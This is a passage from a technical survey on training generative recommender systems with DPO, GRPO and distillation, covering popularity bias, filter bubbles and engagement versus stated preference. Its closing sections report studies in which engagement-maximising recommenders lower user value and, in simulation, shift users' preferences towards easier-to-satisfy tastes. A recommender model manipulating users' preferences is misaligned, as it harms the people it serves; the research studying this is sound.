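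Training on a teacher's probabilities may also reduce the harm from false negatives. If a user chose film C but would have enjoyed H, supervised training treats H as wrong. A teacher might instead give C a probability of 0.5 and H 0.3, so the student learns that H is a reasonable suggestion.

But the teacher's probabilities also reflect exposure. Yi and colleagues found that ordinary on-policy distillation made the student favour popular items more. The student then generated unpopular items less often, so the teacher had fewer chances to correct it. Their method, HERO, trains one teacher mainly on popular items and another mainly on unpopular ones, and uses whichever suits the item the user chose. It also trains the student on the correct codes of unpopular items, even when the student doesn't generate them.

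On data from Alibaba's wholesale site, 1688, HERO's top 240 suggestions included an item the user clicked in 58.2% of page views, compared with 57.4% for supervised training and 56.9% for GRPO. For unpopular items, the figures were 54.2% for HERO, 53.0% for supervised training and 50.0% for GRPO. When HERO used only the teacher for popular items, its figure for unpopular items fell to 49.8%. The comparison doesn't include DPO.

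### Online tests without a DPO control

The next table lists the main online tests. Except for Deng and colleagues' test, none includes a version trained with DPO.

| Test | Platform | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, IPA | Kuaishou | Same model without DPO | +0.47 points of watch time |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, P-Score reward | Kuaishou | Same model without this reward | +0.21% watch time |
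| *OneMall* | Kuaishou shopping | Existing service | +4.5% to +11.7% orders |
| Song and colleagues, DeGRe | Taobao Flash Shopping | Ranking items one by one | +2.1% orders |
| Xu and colleagues, AdaGRPO | JD.com | Production system | +0.43% product page views |
| Yi and colleagues, HERO | 1688 | Existing generative recommender | +3.4% sales value |

The percentages can't be ranked because the platforms, measures and baselines differ. OneMall's gains, for example, include the effects of a new architecture and new item codes as well as reinforcement learning. HERO's result has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 6.1%. At JD.com, an earlier test of GRPO mixed with supervised training found no significant change in page views, but that test ran in different weeks against a different control.

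The industry's move from DPO to group-based training and distillation therefore rests on offline scores and engineering arguments. A direct test would send part of the traffic to a model trained with DPO. Its preference pairs would be the best and worst of the same generated candidates used in GRPO, scored by the same ranking model. OneMall's developers had already trained such a model for their offline comparison.

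## Over-optimisation toward user behaviour

A recommender can exaggerate the behaviour in its log. If half of what a user watches is thrillers, the recommender may suggest almost nothing else. It can also reproduce the log accurately and still serve users badly, because people don't always value what they click on or watch. Choosing different negatives or a larger β can reduce exaggeration, but neither helps when behaviour is a poor guide to what people want.

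### How DPO exaggerates a log

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, derive the policy that DPO reaches on logged pairs if training runs all the way to its optimum. They put the reward that best fits such pairs, log(p/q) plus a constant, into the formula for DPO's optimal policy, which gives

π_opt(i) = π_ref(i) × (p(i)/q(i))^(1/β) / Z

where p(i) and q(i) are again item i's shares of a user's winners and negatives, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

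Suppose a catalogue has three items, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and the training program samples negatives uniformly. The table shows the optimal policy for three values of β.

| Share of winners | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |

With β = 1, the policy recommends each item as often as users chose it in the log. With β = 0.1, a common choice for text, it recommends the top item almost every time, although users chose that item only half the time. If the reference model has already learned the log's proportions from supervised fine-tuning, the policy recommends the top item 66% of the time even at β = 1.

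Drawing negatives in proportion to popularity removes the effect, because p/q is then 1 for all three items and the policy stays at the reference for any β.

Accuracy measures can miss this exaggeration or even improve because of it. If the recommender picks one item at random according to the policy's probabilities, it matches the user's choice 38% of the time at β = 1 (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) and 50% of the time at β = 0.1. The hit rate rises even though the half of users who would have chosen something else almost never see it. The exponent doesn't change the order of the three items, so a recommender that sorts by probability and shows the top ten would give the same list at every β in this example. The exaggeration matters most for systems that sample their recommendations, or whose reference model ranks items differently from the log.

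### Popularity bias with and without a history

In the formula, p depends on the user. For someone who listens only to Hungarian jazz, the item with the largest p may be obscure, and DPO would exaggerate that taste instead of favouring hits. The theorem predicts popularity bias most directly when the recommender has no information about the user, since p is then each item's overall popularity.

Gao and colleagues tested this cold-start case on MovieLens and Goodreads. They sampled 100 items, divided them into five groups by popularity, and trained a language model on 4,096 examples that had no user history and used random negatives. After supervised fine-tuning, the model recommended items from the most popular group slightly more often than others, and after DPO nearly all its recommendations came from that group.

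Their main experiments give the model a user history, and the results are quite different. The next table shows the percentage of recommendations that went to the three most recommended items. The supervised baseline is BIGRec, and all the models use the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The last two columns are versions of SPRec, Gao and colleagues' remedy.

| Dataset | Supervised | DMPO | S-DPO | SPRec, random negatives | SPRec |
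|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 25.6 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 15.1 |
| Goodreads | 31.7 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 33.8 | 21.7 |
| CDs and vinyl | 26.0 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 25.4 | 16.7 |
| Steam (games) | 39.1 | 29.9 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 25.6 |

The two earlier DPO methods, DMPO and S-DPO, made recommendations slightly more concentrated on Goodreads, hardly changed them on MovieLens, and made them less concentrated on the other two datasets. These results don't fit the claim that DPO inherently biases a recommender towards a few items. Supervised fine-tuning had already produced most of the concentration.

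Later evidence is more favourable to the claim. Zhao and colleagues, who developed CausalDPO, report that DPO training increased recommendations of items in the most popular of five groups and reduced recommendations of those in the least popular. The difference from earlier results may come from the choice of β, the number of negatives or the data. Evidence from deployed systems is inconclusive, because HERO's gains on unpopular items came from distillation and were not compared with the results of a DPO model.

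The exaggeration can also narrow what one person sees, an effect often called a filter bubble. Suppose the three items in the example are genres, and thrillers make up 50% of a user's viewing. With β = 0.5, the recommender shows thrillers 66% of the time. If the user then clicks on everything at the same rate, the new log is also 66% thrillers, and a second round of training from a uniform reference raises their share to 87%. Gao and colleagues argue that DPO makes filter bubbles worse, but they trained on fixed logs, so their experiments don't show how a user's recommendations would change over repeated rounds.

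### Training against the model's own suggestions

SPRec uses self-play to generate the losing items for DPO. In each round, the current model makes a recommendation for every training example. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the items users chose, after which DPO treats those items as winners and the model's own recommendations as losers. An item that the model recommends too often also appears often as a loser, so training lowers its probability more. Gao and colleagues ran five rounds, each on 2,048 examples.

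The theorem shows where this process should lead. With the current model π_t as both the reference and the source of negatives, the optimal next policy is proportional to

π_t × (p/π_t)^(1/β)

If π_t already equals p, the policy does not change. SPRec can therefore correct a model that exaggerates patterns in the log, but it still trains the model to match the log, including its exposure bias. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address the popularity bias already present after supervised fine-tuning.

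A small β can also make self-play overshoot. With β = 1, one fully optimised round takes the policy to p. With β = 0.5, the next policy is proportional to p²/π_t, so the top item's probability in the example would alternate between 0.33 and 0.66. With β below 0.5, the swings would grow. In practice, each DPO phase makes only one pass through the data, so it probably stops well before its optimum, and the supervised step also pulls the model towards the log.

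As the table shows, SPRec reduced concentration on all four datasets compared with supervised training. It also recommended a wider range of items. On Goodreads, 20.9% of its recommendations were distinct titles, compared with 14.2% for the supervised model. But on Steam, the version with random negatives did just as well, so the gain there must have come from the rest of the procedure rather than from self-play negatives.

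The effect on accuracy varied. SPRec had the highest NDCG@5 on MovieLens and Steam, but on Goodreads it scored 0.025, against 0.031 for both DMPO and S-DPO. The Goodreads comparison is uncertain because there were only 1,000 test cases, and SPRec placed the right item in the top five in 33 of them, compared with 42 for S-DPO. The supervised step matters a good deal for accuracy. Without it, recommendations on MovieLens were more varied, with the three most recommended items receiving only 8.4% of the total, but NDCG@5 fell from 0.032 to 0.015.

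### Is DPO mode-seeking or mass-covering?

Gao and colleagues blame the concentration on DPO being "mode-seeking", meaning that it fits the highest peaks of a distribution and neglects the rest. Li and colleagues, who developed α-DPO for image models, call existing DPO objectives "mass-covering", meaning that they spread probability over everything in the data. The two descriptions refer to different parts of the method, so they do not contradict each other.

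Both terms describe what happens when a model can't match its target exactly. Forward KL, the divergence from the target to the policy, is large when the policy rarely produces something common in the target. Reverse KL, from the policy to the target, is large when the policy often produces something rare in the target. Suppose the target gives two good films a probability of 0.495 each and a bad film 0.01, and the model can represent only the two policies in the table.

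| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each film | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.98 for one good film, 0.01 for each of the others | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Minimising forward KL selects the first policy, which recommends the bad film far too often, while minimising reverse KL selects the second, which almost never recommends a good film. If the model could represent the target, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them wouldn't matter.

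The reverse KL that Gao and colleagues refer to is the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) in the objective behind DPO. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which they cite, also describes the reverse KL used in DPO as mode-seeking. But this penalty pulls the policy towards the reference, so it can't cause the concentration. In the three-item example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 gives the penalty ten times the weight and lowers the top item's probability from 0.99 to 0.50.

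Li and colleagues are describing the divergence that the DPO loss minimises. The derivation of DPO showed that the original objective minimises a reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_opt). Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that a general form of the DPO loss follows the gradient of forward KL instead. *Cal-DPO* (2024) also links DPO's loss to forward KL. In a test on film reviews, Ji and colleagues found that DPO gave too much probability to continuations that the fine-tuned model rarely wrote, as forward KL would predict.

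The proof assumes that training compares a very large number of answers, all drawn from the reference model and scored by a reward model. In a recommender log, by contrast, users supply the winners and the negatives are often random items. The result makes "mass-covering" a reasonable description of the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that a recommender trained on a log will spread its suggestions widely.

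The concentration in SPRec's theorem comes from the exponent 1/β, which changes the target. With β = 0.1, the target assigns a probability of 0.99 to one item, and a sufficiently flexible model will learn that target whichever divergence it minimises, even a mass-covering one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where a weak penalty tends to produce a concentrated target with KL in either direction. Gao and colleagues are therefore right that a small β favours a few items, but they give the wrong reason.

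Limited capacity can add to the concentration in reinforcement learning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward that is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose one policy gives valid answers 90% of the time at a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model, while a narrower one manages 95% at a divergence of 3. The narrower policy scores higher if 0.05/β is greater than 2, meaning β is below 0.025. This argument uses reverse KL, so it applies to the original objective. With limited capacity, DPO's loss may instead spread probability too widely.

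### When longer sessions leave users worse off

A recommender that avoids all this exaggeration still learns from behaviour, which can differ from what people value. The three main studies discussed here examine engagement signals such as clicks, replies and time spent. Their findings about these signals apply to any method that uses them as labels, including DPO, but the studies measured effects in other systems and did not test DPO.

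Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The deliberate side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability s. The impulsive side carries on regardless with probability m, which the paper calls "moreishness", as with a bowl of potato chips. Every item also costs the user 1, the value of doing something else. If the user opens the app at all, the averages are

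session length = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

net value = (v − 1)/(1 − s) − m/(1 − m)

The term m/(1 − m) is the time the user spends on the app after they would have preferred to stop. It lengthens the session and lowers its value by the same amount. The table shows the effect of making content more moreish, with v = 2 and s = 0.8.

| Moreishness m | Session length (items) | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
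| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The longest session a user will accept gives them no net benefit. If sessions get any longer, the user expects, on reflection, to lose by using the app and stops opening it. A platform that measures only session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly left.

A session of nine items can also be good for the user. If m is 0 and s rises to 0.89, the session length is again nine, but the net value is 9 instead of 1, so session length alone can't distinguish these cases. Kleinberg and colleagues don't assume that moreish content is always bad. In another of their examples, the value of each item rises with moreishness, so engagement and value grow together at first and diverge later.

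DPO would inherit this problem through its labels. If a developer treats the longer session as the winner, a feed with m = 0.8 beats a feed with m = 0, although it gives the user only a fifth of the value. Conservative DPO and similar losses help with occasional wrong labels, but these labels are consistently wrong in the same direction, so more of them would only make the recommender more confident. Return visits may be a better signal, because in this model of user behaviour the user's deliberate side decides whether to open the app. However, the model is theoretical and assumes that users can predict on average how much they will get out of a visit.

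### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

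Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. The algorithm also chose tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform, so people spent longer with political tweets that they said they wanted less.

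Across all tweets, engagement agreed weakly with what people said, so these results don't show that it is worthless as a signal. The conflict was in political tweets. A recommender trained with DPO on replies and viewing time could have the same problem with political posts, but the study doesn't show how many preference pairs would have the wrong winner. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

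An obvious response is to build preference pairs from what users say. Milli and colleagues tried something close to this. They re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said about them and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other side were removed, and hostility fell because attacks on the reader's own side were removed. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, they greatly reduced the number of attacks without showing people more from their own side.

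The pool of tweets was small, and engagement-based ranking had selected about half of it, so a platform choosing from millions of tweets might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Milli and colleagues note that Agan and colleagues (2023) found the reverse pattern on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by engagement increased it.

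Asking people what they want gives better labels, but DPO could still exaggerate the preferences they state. Suppose tweets from a user's own political side make up 60% of the winners in survey-based pairs, 50% of the negatives and 50% of the reference model's suggestions. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would show that side 98% of the time, because the exponent 1/β amplifies the difference between winners and negatives.

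### Can a recommender change what people prefer?

The discussion so far has assumed that the user's preferences are fixed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) considers recommenders that change them. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content is available for them. A system that maximises engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move users towards those tastes.

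Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pushed the whole group towards one set of preferences. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, did so less strongly. As a baseline, they used the preferences users would have developed if recommendations were random. They then measured how much less engaging the chosen items would have been to a user with those baseline preferences. On this measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a version penalised for such shifts.

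The size of these effects depends on the simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had measured how much of this undesirable influence occurs in practice. Later experiments with real people give some reason to doubt one form of it. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023), which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over two weeks to three months. That study could not capture slower effects, such as users learning to post whatever the algorithm promotes, and it concerned political attitudes rather than tastes in films or products.

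DPO with pairs based on immediate clicks resembles the short-sighted recommender. Its loss does not reward making a user easier to please later, so the model has no direct incentive to change users. It could still change them as a side effect, especially if developers keep retraining it on reactions to its own suggestions. If the preferred option in each pair is the one that led to more engagement over several months, the model does have that incentive, even without a reward model in the loss.

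This complicates one of SPRec's proposals for future work, to move from predicting the next item towards optimising long-term engagement. That would address the narrow focus on single recommendations, but it also produced the largest preference shifts in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. Their test could help developers compare the two kinds of training before release. It learns from past interactions how users' preferences change, then simulates how users would respond to a new recommender, which need not use reinforcement learning.
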